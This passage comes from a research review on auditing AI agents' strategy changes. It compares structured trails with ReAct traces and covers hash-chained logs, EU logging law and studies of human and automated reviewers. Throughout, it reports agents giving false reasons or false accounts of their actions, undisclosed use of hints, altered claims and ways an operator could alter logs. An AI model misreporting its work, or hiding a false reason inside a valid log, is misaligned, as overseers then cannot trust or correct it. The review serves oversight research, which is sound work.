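|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 16 | 14 | 74% | 0.63 |
| Exhaustiveness | 25 | 9 | 79% | 0.28 |
| Linguistic quality | 16 | 7 | 84% | 0.52 |
| Overall quality | 33 | 11 | 67% | 0.41 |

The judge agreed with people on exhaustiveness 79% of the time, but approving every explanation would have produced 71% agreement, because people approved 61 of the 86. The judge rejected only 11 explanations, including nine of the 25 that people had rejected. It rejected none of the seven direct explanations that people found incomplete. Vineis and colleagues conclude that it cannot replace human raters on exhaustiveness.

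The judge did much better at finding unfaithful explanations. For that criterion, it compared each explanation with the system's structured report, while the people used the original trace. It caught 14 of the 16 explanations that people had rejected, but its overall agreement with them implies that it also rejected about 20 that they had accepted. A reconstructed report can therefore help a judge find suspicious explanations, as long as a person checks the ones it flags.

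### Tracing a conclusion back to its evidence

Auditors often start from an agent's conclusion and want to know what supports it. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) present a tool that runs alongside an unmodified agent and uses what it captures of the session to reconstruct a graph linking conclusions to their support. They tested it with the coding agent Codex.

The graph has three layers. The bottom layer contains trace records, which ordinary code extracts from the session transcript. A second language model, the tracer, groups these records into evidence nodes, such as a command and its output, and then groups the evidence nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting data or validating a result. Files, plots and other products have their own nodes. The tracer also adds typed links, including "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer can start at the final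 claim, follow a "supports" link to a table, find the script that produced the table, and open the original command.

The "informs" link is the closest to a trigger, since it connects a result to the later plan or action it shaped. In one of two case studies, the agent had to add a function to NetworkX, a Python network library, to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. The finished code contains a single function, and the agent reported one passing run in its final message, but the graph shows that the safeguard was a later correction and identifies the test that covered it.

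However, a wrong link could mislead a reviewer. Kim and colleagues warn that the two upper layers are the tracer's interpretation and may be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the interface keeps the original records accessible. They did not compare their graphs with human references or test whether the graphs help reviewers find more errors. For now, a "supports" link is best treated as a suggestion about where to look.

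### When the logs are missing

Both of these methods need a trace, and an auditor may not have one. People copy agents' output into emails and reports without the details of the run. Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor could still work out which agent in a team wrote each part of a text.

Implicit execution tracing slightly alters each agent's word probabilities in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor who has the keys moves a window across the final text, scores each stretch against the patterns, and looks for places where the best match changes. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The recovered passages overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%.

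The results were much weaker in a separate test where the researchers removed all agent identifiers. Agent-level attribution was between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Even 24.5% is too low to hold a particular agent responsible for a passage.

The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, so it is another way of capturing information during the run. It can help establish who wrote a passage, but not why. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that no recovery method can add a field that nobody captured.

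### Append-only logs and hash chains

An auditor needs to know that nobody has altered a record since it was made, whether it was made during the run or reconstructed later. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection: none, an append-only log (new entries can go at the end, but nobody can delete or reorder old ones), a log whose entries are linked with hashes, and a hash-linked log that also carries digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a text. Any change to the text almost certainly changes the hash, and finding a different text with the same hash is practically impossible.

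dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, built a system for coding agents around an append-only log. The agents cannot edit project files directly. An agent submits a proposed change, and ordinary software checks it against a required format and a list of permitted actions. The software then writes the files, adds events to the log and works out the project's current state from the log, such as which tasks are finished. To verify the project, it replays every event from the beginning, computes a hash of the resulting state and compares this with the stored hash.

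The check passed in two software projects. In the larger one, four language models worked on a clinical dashboard for about 15 hours and generated 86 events. But dos Santos Filho does not report any attempt to tamper with a log. His check also hashes the project's state rather than the events, so someone could rewrite an agent's explanation in an event without changing the hash, as long as the task list stayed the same. He states that the system records an event before any irreversible effect, but his list of steps puts writing the files first. If the system follows that list, a crash between the two steps could leave a changed file with no record.

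A hash chain protects the events themselves. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a format in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. He submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but it is an individual's draft and not a standard. The formula is:

prev_hash(*N*) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(*N* − 1))))

JCS writes the previous record in a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same characters. SHA-256 then hashes the result, and "hex" writes the hash as 64 characters. The first record stores no hash because it has no predecessor. The table below shows an invented chain for the payment agent, with shortened hashes.

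| Record | Content | Stored hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | None | 4b1e |
| 2 | Error log shows an expired certificate | 4b1e | 90c7 |
| 3 | Strategy change, with record 2 as its trigger | 90c7 | e25a |
| 4 | Outcome: 0.3% of payments fail | e25a | 17df |

Suppose someone later edits record 3 to name a user's instruction as the trigger. The hash of record 3 changes and no longer matches the "e25a" stored in record 4. A verifier that recomputes the hashes in order finds the mismatch. To hide the edit, the person would have to update record 4, which changes its hash, and then every record after it.

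Someone who controls the whole log can do that, or delete records from the end. Sharif therefore recommends storing a hash of the entire session in a separate append-only system. His format also allows signatures, which a forger cannot produce without the signing key. Signatures offer little protection against an operator who holds the key.

The draft also allows records to be deleted, since privacy law may require it. A marker replaces the deleted record and keeps its original hash, and verifiers accept the resulting mismatch. An auditor should therefore find out who can create these markers and whether the stated reasons for deletion are valid.

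### Why an intact log can contain a false reason

A valid hash chain shows that the records haven't changed since they entered the chain, but not that they were true. If the payment agent cited the expired certificate as its reason but was actually following a checklist, the chain would preserve the false reason.

Writing the record earlier helps to some extent. In the August 2026 revision of his draft, Sharif added a field showing whether a record was written before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, he would require one record before any change to an outside system and another afterwards. This would suit the two-stage record of a strategy change described earlier. But the component that writes the record also fills in this field, so an auditor may need an outside timestamp to confirm it. An agent can also give a false reason even before it acts.

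Separate recorders can catch an agent's false reports about its actions. Vispute and Kadam describe three that the agent cannot alter: one logs messages between the agent and its tools, one logs shell commands, and one logs file changes. A program compares these logs with the agent's own account and calculates a fidelity score. In one case from their deployment, the agent reported searching the Montreal region, but its call specified Ashburn. The recorders can show what the agent did but not why.

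Sharif's format has another drawback for auditing strategy changes. To protect privacy, it stores no raw inputs or outputs, and only a hash of the agent's reasoning. In his example, a payment agent approves a £500 transfer, and the record gives a confidence of 0.97 and a hash of the reasoning. The format has a field for how many alternatives the agent considered, but none for what they were. An auditor has to get the original text from another system and can then check it against the hash, but cannot recover the text from the hash if the operator has deleted it.

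### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some operators to keep logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I. An agent that repairs a web shop's payment system probably isn't high-risk.

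Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the Act's purposes for the logs: to help identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to support the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and to let deployers, the organisations that use the system, monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the Act also sets minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. According to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and providers must keep the logs that they control.

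These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, amended the Act to postpone them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* defers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both Article 12 and the deployers' duty to keep logs.

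Sharif's draft is unreliable on these points. Its August revision still gives the old date. It also attributes to Article 12 a six-month retention period and a requirement to follow recognised standards, neither of which appears in the article.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs of events but does not mention an agent's reasons. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a proposed reading of the law, and regulators may settle on a narrower one, under which an operator could comply with a log that records every tool call but not what triggered any change of strategy.

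## Comparing structured trails with ReAct traces

A ReAct trace contains an agent's tool calls, their results and many of its stated reasons. A structured trail takes extra work to write, so it is worth having only if it helps a reader find or judge something hard to get from the trace. The payment run is short enough that a reader can check this by hand.

### The payment run in both formats

The table below shows the whole run as a ReAct trace, though a real trace would be one continuous text. The trace is invented, like the rest of the example, and its step numbers match those in the complete record above.

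| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database is probably overloaded | Measure the failure rate | 12% of payments fail |
| 2 | None | List recent software releases | None this week |
| 3 | None | Count open database connections | 41 of 200 in use |
| 4 | None | Measure query times | Normal |
| 5 | It may still slow down at busy moments | Search for slow queries | Two, both last night |
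| 6 | Could the payment provider be down? | Open the provider's status page | Request timed out |
| 7 | None | Read the error log | Certificate expired |
| 8 | Renew the certificate, then check the failures again | Look up the renewal command | Command found |
| 9 | None | Renew the certificate | Renewed |
| 10 | None | Restart the payment server | Restarted |
| 11 | None | Wait ten minutes | Done |
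| 12 | Did that work? | Measure the failure rate | 0.3% of payments fail |

The agent changed strategy once, so the trail is a single complete record. The next table compares where a reader would find eight pieces of information.

| What the reader wants to know | ReAct trace | Structured trail |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier plan | Find in step 1 | Stated |
| Evidence against it | Infer from steps 3 to 5 | Stated, citing step 4 |
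| Trigger | Infer from the order of steps 7 and 8 | Stated, citing step 7 |
| Explanations still open | Infer from the failed request in step 6 | Stated: provider outage |
| New plan | Find in step 8 | Stated |
| Expected result | Missing | Stated |
| Outcome | Find in step 12 | Stated, citing step 12 |
| Whether certificate errors stopped | Infer from steps 9 to 12 that the agent did not check | Stated: not checked |

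The reader has to go through all 12 steps of the ReAct trace to find three of the eight answers and infer four more, and the eighth, the expected result, is missing. The structured trail gives all eight in one record, and the reader needs to open only steps 4, 7 and 12 to check its pointers. The reader can't tell from either format whether the expired certificate really prompted the change, or whether renewing it fixed the payments.

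This count favours the trail, because the eight questions are the trail's own fields. The trace also contains information that the record omits. At step 10 the agent restarted the payment server, which could be an alternative explanation for the recovery, since a restart can clear faults unrelated to certificates. A reader of the record alone would have no reason to consider it. At step 6 the agent tried to check the provider and failed, whereas the record states only that an outage was not ruled out. At step 5 the agent still suspected the database after seeing normal query times, so step 4 was less conclusive than the record suggests.

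A ReAct trace keeps such details because nobody has to decide in advance which ones matter, but reviewers may not read them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents through spot-checking and rules of thumb, not full review. A reader who samples four of the 12 steps will probably miss the restart. The same paper notes that readers' confidence can rise more than their accuracy. Because a trail points into the trace, a reader can use both, so the useful comparison is between the trace alone and the trace with a trail.

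### One run in two formats, or two different agents

A researcher can show readers the same finished run as either a trace or a trail, so that any difference in what they find comes from the presentation. A researcher can also compare a ReAct agent with an agent that works differently, such as one that must fill in a record before it changes plan. The runs themselves then differ, and a better result may have nothing to do with how easy the records are to read.

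People often confuse how an agent behaves with how easy its trace is to follow. *Reflecting with Two Voices* (2025) faults ReAct's traces because they "lack structured strategy evolution", and connects this with repeated clicks and lower success on web tasks. This finding is about the behavior of two agents, so it doesn't show which agent's trace is easier for an auditor to follow.

Asking a model for a different format can change its answers. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same small model, one that reasons in ordinary prose and one that writes named steps. On medical calculations that use a formula, the prose version got 75.9% right and the named-step version 83.6%. On calculations that apply a list of rules, the figures were 38.4% and 43.2%. An agent that writes a structured trail during the run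 may therefore make different decisions from the same agent without one, so its run can't be treated as a ReAct run recorded in another format.

A study can also hold the trace format fixed and vary the agent. Alderete and colleagues gave all three of their puzzle-solving agents the same trace structure, which let them compare the agents turn by turn.

### Studies that changed only the format

No published study appears to have asked human experts to judge the same runs presented both as trigger-outcome trails and as ReAct traces, so there are no agreement figures for that comparison. The closest evidence comes from studies of other structured views.

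In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) present VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a flow of actions, with failed actions in red and links to the underlying records. They tested it against the agent's ordinary log with 20 people who had used coding agents. With VibeTrace, participants answered 95% of questions about the run correctly and took 44.0 seconds on average, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the log. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a smaller test in which eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. Accuracy was 93% with the new interface and 80% with the agent's native trace viewer, and participants answered every type of question faster with the new interface.

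Both studies mainly measure how well people can look things up and diagnose failures. Neither examined whether a change of plan was justified, and their displays show the agent's actions but not what triggered them.

When people have to decide whether the agent's work is sound, the benefit looks smaller. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants used the ordinary trace, a list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent had estimated a child's price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

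The researchers then tried three kinds of summary, with the full trace still available: a flowchart of actions, a text with linked citations, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The participants' explanations are more informative than these percentages. Several explained that they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

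In the last study, the team tested a new interface that set out the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster (effect size −0.65, the difference between averages in standard deviations). Their accuracy hardly changed (effect size 0.18), but when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (effect size 0.85).

That last result is a concern for anyone designing a trail, because a neat record of trigger, change and outcome summarizes a process and may look reasonable even when the decision was poor. The fields for alternatives not ruled out and results not checked are closer to the specification's list of assumptions, which participants praised and sometimes used to find errors. A display of the trail should probably put those fields first.

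Ratings of how readable a format seems are weaker evidence. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts rated a graph of a scientific agent's run 4.43 on average for interpretability, and rated raw dialogues, logs and code 2.51 for usability. These scores are for different criteria, and neither measures whether the experts caught more errors. Vineis and colleagues at least had people rate explanations of the same runs, and the difference in ratings favored their structured method for ReAct traces and for both of their other trace sources.

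Experts have judged individual changes of approach, but only in one format. In *Toward Counterfactual Learning for Selective Re-Examination in Agentic Visual Search* (2026), three experts from the research group judged whether an agent had good reason to look again at part of an image. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. They agreed less on whether the agent's thoughts matched its actions, which suggests that a stated reason is harder to rate than the decision.

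### How to run a fair test

A fair test would start with finished runs from one ReAct agent. Researchers would build a trail for each run using only what the trace contains, so that the trail adds no evidence. For each run, randomly chosen experts would get the trace alone, and others would get the same trace with the trail linked to it. Each expert would see some runs in each format but no run twice, so that neither reviewer skill nor run difficulty could skew the result. The AgentGUI study balanced its two runs and two interfaces in this way, but with only eight people.

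Before building the trails, the researchers would plant errors in some runs and leave others sound. In the payment run, they could replace the log line at step 7 with a warning that the certificate expires next month. The agent would then renew a valid certificate, and a good reviewer should object that the trigger did not justify the change. Each error has to enter the trail through the trace, because the group without a trail could not find an error that existed only in the trail.

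The test should also include errors in steps that the trail does not cite, such as an unjustified restart at step 10. Otherwise it would not detect the main danger of a trail, which is that readers stop looking at the rest of the run. For the same reason, someone who has not seen the trails should write any questions about the runs.

The main measures would be the share of planted errors that reviewers find, the number of sound decisions they wrongly reject, and the time they take. Reviewers' confidence is also worth recording, given what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found. *ReTrace* (2025), which compared two interactive views of a model's reasoning with the raw text, also measured mental workload. Reviewers will know which format they have, but the people who match their findings to the planted errors don't need to know.

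Such a test would take a lot of expert time. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each read 20 research runs, with about 155 actions and 286 claims per run. One pass through the 20 runs took 25 to 50 hours, or 75 to 150 minutes per run. At that rate, 12 experts reviewing eight runs each would need 120 to 240 hours in total.

### DeReAct changes the agent itself

In ReAct, the same model chooses each action and decides when the task is finished. Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, split this loop into three modules:

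- The Brain reads the current summary of the task, called the STATE, and a limited window of raw history. It proposes an intent and a command, using the same prompt as the ReAct agent.
- The Critic accepts or rejects the command and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The command runs only if the Critic accepts it with a confidence of at least 0.7. Otherwise the Brain gets feedback and nothing in the environment changes.
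- The Context Manager reads the result of each command and rewrites the STATE to contain only what the environment supports, leaving out the Brain's unverified reasoning. It also decides whether the task is complete. If the Brain offers a final answer without enough evidence, the run continues.

On GAIA questions, the Critic checks for syntax errors and clear violations of the question's constraints. It does not judge strategy. The GAIA prompt for the Context Manager tells it to label each fact as confirmed, calculated, approximate or indirect, and to keep a list of unresolved concerns. In the payment run, a Context Manager with a similar prompt might have refused to finish at step 12 because the agent had not checked whether the certificate errors had stopped.

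Vohra and colleagues ran both designs three times on 165 GAIA questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the Brain. Claude Opus 4.7 then read each complete trace without the reference answer. It judged whether the final answer followed from information in the trace, whether the agent had used the required sources, and whether the agent admitted to guessing.

| Result on GAIA with Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | DeReAct |
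|---|---|---|
| Correct answers per attempt | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| Evidence complete, all answers | 61.3% | 69.7% |
| Evidence complete, wrong answers | 29.8% | 44.6% |
| Required sources used | 82.7% | 89.1% |
| Admitted guessing, all answers | 21.0% | 15.1% |
| Admitted guessing, correct answers | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Admitted guessing, wrong answers | 47.0% | 32.0% |
| Average cost per run | $1.70 | $4.85 |

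DeReAct cost about 2.9 times as much as ReAct and gave better-supported answers, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Most of the improvement in support came from wrong answers, which has a drawback for auditors. An agent's admission that it is guessing is a useful warning, and it accompanied almost half of the wrong answers under ReAct but a third under DeReAct. More of DeReAct's wrong answers also came with evidence that the judge considered complete, so they would be harder to spot.

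The ratings come from a single model in the same family as the agent, and Vohra and colleagues don't report checking them against human ratings. The Context Manager's instructions also emphasize what the judge looks for. Because the two designs produced different runs, the comparison can't show whether a reader would understand the same run better in a different format.

The quality of the Context Manager matters a good deal. When the researchers kept the long history window but used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the Context Manager, it rejected 95.9% of proposed final answers and accuracy fell to 56.6%, five points below ReAct. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software faults, the stronger version cost the same as ReAct on average. It raised the share of runs with appropriate testing only from 78.2% to 80.8% and fixed 65.6% of faults, against 65.9% for ReAct. Vohra and colleagues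 suggest that coding agents can already judge from test results when to stop. With weaker models as the Brain, DeReAct did raise accuracy, by 6.5 to 7 points for Qwen3-Coder.

The STATE is not a structured trail, because the Context Manager replaces it at every step and the GAIA prompt includes an instruction to remove data that turns out to be wrong. After the payment agent found the certificate, the database hypothesis might disappear from the STATE. To audit strategy changes, an operator would have to save every version of the STATE, along with the Context Manager's reasons for rejecting answers. Those rejections could be valuable records, because each one is a dated trigger from outside the Brain.

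### Human reviewers with an audit agent

One small trial has tested the planted-error method with people. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent that saves every query, report and code version in a tree of checkpoints. A separate audit agent can search these checkpoints, trace a claim to its source and rerun an analysis when a scientist asks.

The researchers generated a paper from a run on predicting the effects of protein mutations, then inserted errors that misrepresented the code's results or the agent's logs. Eight reviewers had an hour to find the errors. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the checkpoints and the audit agent.

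| Result | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different inserted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The gap is large even for groups this small, but it has at least two possible causes. The second group had both more evidence and an assistant to search it, and no group had the checkpoints without the assistant. The first group also could not have found any inserted error that was visible only in the logs. The result supports giving reviewers the full package, but it does not show how much the organisation of the records contributed.

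The other 19 findings from the second group matched no inserted error. Some may be real faults in the original work and others false alarms. In one session the audit agent reported a numerical inconsistency but withdrew it after the reviewer pointed to a figure showing that the two numbers measured different things. Reviewers therefore still have to check the agent's findings and challenge those that seem wrong.

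Queen and colleagues also tested automated auditors on traces from three systems that had classified variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, another AI research system called Kosmos, and a coding agent working in a loop. They took 50 claims from each system and altered 25 to make the results look better. Using DiscoveryAgent's trace, GPT-5.6-Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were altered with the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged. Scores on the other two traces were lower. When the auditor had DiscoveryAgent's report but no trace, its F1 was 0.268, so it needed the evidence in the trace and could not rely on suspicious wording.

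The three systems had done different work, so their traces differed in more than layout. The auditors' mistakes are the best evidence that layout mattered. In the Kosmos trace, a summary pointed to another output containing the true value of a coverage figure, and only three of six audits noticed that the claim had risen from 44.3% to 58.7%. In the coding agent's trace, all three audits missed the deletion of a warning about reusing validation data, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. A strategy record that cites the exact step would help with both problems. *CodeTracer* (2026) offers some support from coding runs, where adding a tree-shaped index of the trace raised an automated tracer's F1 by 18.3 points.

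### Missing evidence is not a false claim

Research agents often revise a method halfway through a project and then report the result as if it came from the original plan. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call a mismatch between a claim and its sources, code or experiments "claim drift". A revision does not count as drift if the agent documents it and updates its conclusions.

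Their own system, XCIENTIST, provides an example. Its task was to improve a traffic forecasting model by adding corrections to the model's predictions, but the first version replaced the model instead and performed worse. If the system had reported this as a test of the corrections, the claim would have drifted from the method that was tested. A record of the change lets a reader connect each result with the method that produced it.

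Wang, Li and colleagues audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other AI research systems on three projects. They checked whether cited sources supported the design, whether the code matched the described method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. Each check could find a claim supported, drifted or unverifiable. The audit's headline rate combines the last two:

claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) / claims checked

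XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, and it beat all three other systems in every comparison. But the measure's name is misleading, because most of the difference came from missing evidence.

| System | Claim checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 |

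XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same rate of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%, but XCIENTIST's records let the auditor settle far more of the claims. The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra look for more evidence on all 198 unverifiable cases. It found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, and could not settle the other 28. Evidence therefore existed for most of these cases, but an auditor with a limited budget had not found it.

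Human reviewers also checked 20 selected cases and kept the automated label in 14 (70%). The other six labels all changed in the agent's favour. Five claims went from unverifiable to supported after the reviewers recovered execution files or results, and one went from drifted to supported after they clarified what its source covered. The 70% does not measure agreement between the reviewers and the automated auditor, because the reviewers could fetch evidence that the auditor did not have. The cases were also not a random sample.

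The audit also compared different claims from different systems, so it can't isolate the effect of XCIENTIST's records. It does give trail designers a reason to separate "unverifiable" from "wrong". If the two were combined, an agent with poor records would look dishonest, and an operator could improve the agent's score just by saving more files.

### When models rate auditability

A high auditability score can refer to something other than an agent's decisions. Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez (2026), in *TRACE: Tackling Real-World Resource Assignment Problems via Agentic Heuristic Design*, use language models to write programs that assign computing tasks to servers. Their system, which is unrelated to Chang and Chang's record format of the same name, analyzes logs from earlier trials to learn facts such as each server's speed, and uses them to write better assignment rules.

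Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated the best rule from this system and the best from each of four others on a scale of 1 to 5. For auditability, they rated how quickly an operator could find and edit the logic that deals with overloaded processors. The system's rule scored 4.67, and the others scored between 1.33 and 2.00. Each score averages 15 ratings of a single rule, so the models consistently preferred this system's rule, but the scores don't show that the method usually produces readable rules. Ayala-Romero and colleagues call the scores indicative.

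The ranking reversed when the models were asked whether a person could work out an assignment by hand. They gave the same rule 1.00 because it calls a separate prediction model. They gave 5.00 to a three-line rule from another system, even though its arithmetic was unrelated to how the servers behaved. Anyone who rates trails will also have to choose which question to ask. A short record may be easy to follow and still omit what an auditor needs, and these ratings of finished programs don't show how experts would judge such a record.

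### What a program can check in structured reasoning

Some checks need neither a human expert nor an LLM judge. In the format that Leng and colleagues use, the model writes each reasoning step as a line resembling computer code, with a name from a fixed list, its inputs and its outputs. A program can count the steps, compare them and look for gaps, even though they do not have to run as code.

Suppose a medical risk score adds up points from several rules. One step extracts the list of rules from the question, and later steps look up the patient's data, evaluate each rule and add the points. If the first step lists three rules but only two evaluation steps follow, the model has skipped one. If the reasoning were written in ordinary prose, a reader would have to notice the omission. The answer may still be right, for example if the skipped rule contributed no points.

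Leng and colleagues wrote such checks by hand for two sets of medical calculations and compared the results with the model's accuracy.

| Check | Runs that failed it | Accuracy after failing | Accuracy after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data lookup for each rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| One evaluation for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Points added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formula arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

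The first three checks come from rule-based calculations, and failing any of them was associated with a much lower chance of a correct answer. The last check comes from formula-based calculations, and failing it made no difference to that chance. It required exact arithmetic, while the benchmark accepted answers within a tolerance. A program can therefore find a real deviation that has no practical importance, so someone has to decide which deviations matter.

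They also tried a check that needs no hand-written rules. It uses only the sequence of step names and estimates how typical that sequence is for the task. On the rule-based calculations, the trained model was right in 57% of the most typical third of runs and 32% of the least typical third. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 the pattern was reversed (32% and 46% in one version of the check), although that difference could be due to chance. An unusual sequence is therefore a reason to read a run, but it does not show that the run is wrong.

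A structured trail would allow similar checks. A program could list every strategy change with no later outcome, every alternative that the agent dropped without citing evidence, and every run with far more changes than usual. With a ReAct trace, the program would first have to find the changes in free text. Even with a structured trail, though, it could not tell whether an expired certificate was a good reason to stop investigating the database. An agent can also fill in every field correctly and still reason badly. Leng and colleagues' model got the answer right less than half the time even when it evaluated every rule it had listed.

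## Checking that the stated trigger caused the change

A complete, easily searched trail can still give the wrong reason for a change. When the payment agent's record lists the expired certificate as the trigger, it implies that the agent saw the certificate error before changing its plan, that the error was a good reason to change, and that the agent changed its plan because of the error. An auditor can check the first two without running the agent again, but usually not the third.

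### What the record alone can settle

The auditor checks that the trigger occurred by finding the error in step 7, ideally in a tamper-evident log, and confirming that it comes before the new plan at step 8.

To judge whether the error justified the change, a reviewer would need to examine the payment system. Running the agent again wouldn't help, because the answer doesn't depend on what happened inside the model. An expired certificate usually breaks every connection that relies on it, yet 88% of payments were still going through. The reviewer would want to know why, and might find that only one of several servers presented the expired certificate.

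The record can sometimes disprove the causal claim, for example if the trigger appears only after the change. It can also show that a decision doesn't follow from the stated reason. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) tested for such mismatches with poker agents that had to write down their chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand, the rule they were applying and their decision. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42%, wrote a rule that required raising if that chance was above about 22%, and then only called. Misapplied rules like this accounted for a third of its interpretable errors, and in 99.5% of those cases the decision was more cautious than the rule required.

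Haiku's actions differed from its stated decisions in only 0.7% of cases. When Wang had a program find the decision in free text instead of on a labelled line, the apparent mismatch rate was 26.4%, largely because the program mistook options the agent had mentioned and rejected for its decision. A trail with a separate field for the new plan avoids this problem, but even a perfectly consistent record doesn't establish what caused the change.

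### Evidence on whether stated reasons are real

Doubts about ReAct's thoughts go back at least to *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024). The researchers replaced the thoughts in a ReAct prompt's worked examples with text unrelated to the task of finding and moving objects in a simulated house. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, while the rates of two GPT-3.5 models changed by less than four percentage points. Claude Opus's rate fell from 56.6% to 30%.

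Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has minimal influence on performance. This fits their results for the three GPT models but not for Claude Opus. They also changed only the examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether a thought an agent writes during a run leads to its next action.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that models can use a hint in the prompt without disclosing it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) found that explanations can also stress factors that barely affect the decision. Four models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, changed one detail at a time, and recorded whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation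 mentioned the detail.

Tafveez replaced vague background records with a report that the model could search for. This changed 48% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of explanations mentioned the report. When Tafveez instead raised the probability of a problem, the mismatch was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the probability in at least 92% of its explanations, but the increase changed only 30% of its decisions. These were single decisions, not agent runs, and Tafveez chose cases where the edits were likely to matter, so the figures show that such mismatches occur but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

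Other experiments show that written reasoning can control what an agent does next. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, asked two small Qwen models to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of them, even though its history showed the lock. Qwen3.5-9B did the same in 41 of 104 pairs. When the models had to work out the lock's state from a later event, the swap still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

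*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also reports that when researchers transplant reasoning from other decisions into agents in simple grid worlds, the agents follow it. However, individual changes in the agents' beliefs did not consistently explain changes in their preferred action.

A stated trigger therefore involves two causal links, one from the observation to the thought and one from the thought to the action. The swapping experiments support the second link, while Tafveez's results cast doubt on the first. So if a tester removes the certificate error but leaves in the thought "Renew the certificate", the agent will probably renew it anyway.

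### Running the agent again

To test the causal claim, an auditor can repeat the decision with and without the trigger:

1. Define the change to count before running anything, such as "the agent drops the database hypothesis at its next step".
2. Restore the state just before the change, including the model's full context, its version and settings, and the state of its tools.
3. Run the agent several times with the trigger in place.
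4. Run it equally often with the trigger removed or altered, along with any later text that repeats it.
5. Compare how often the change occurs:

effect = P(change | trigger present) − P(change | trigger removed)

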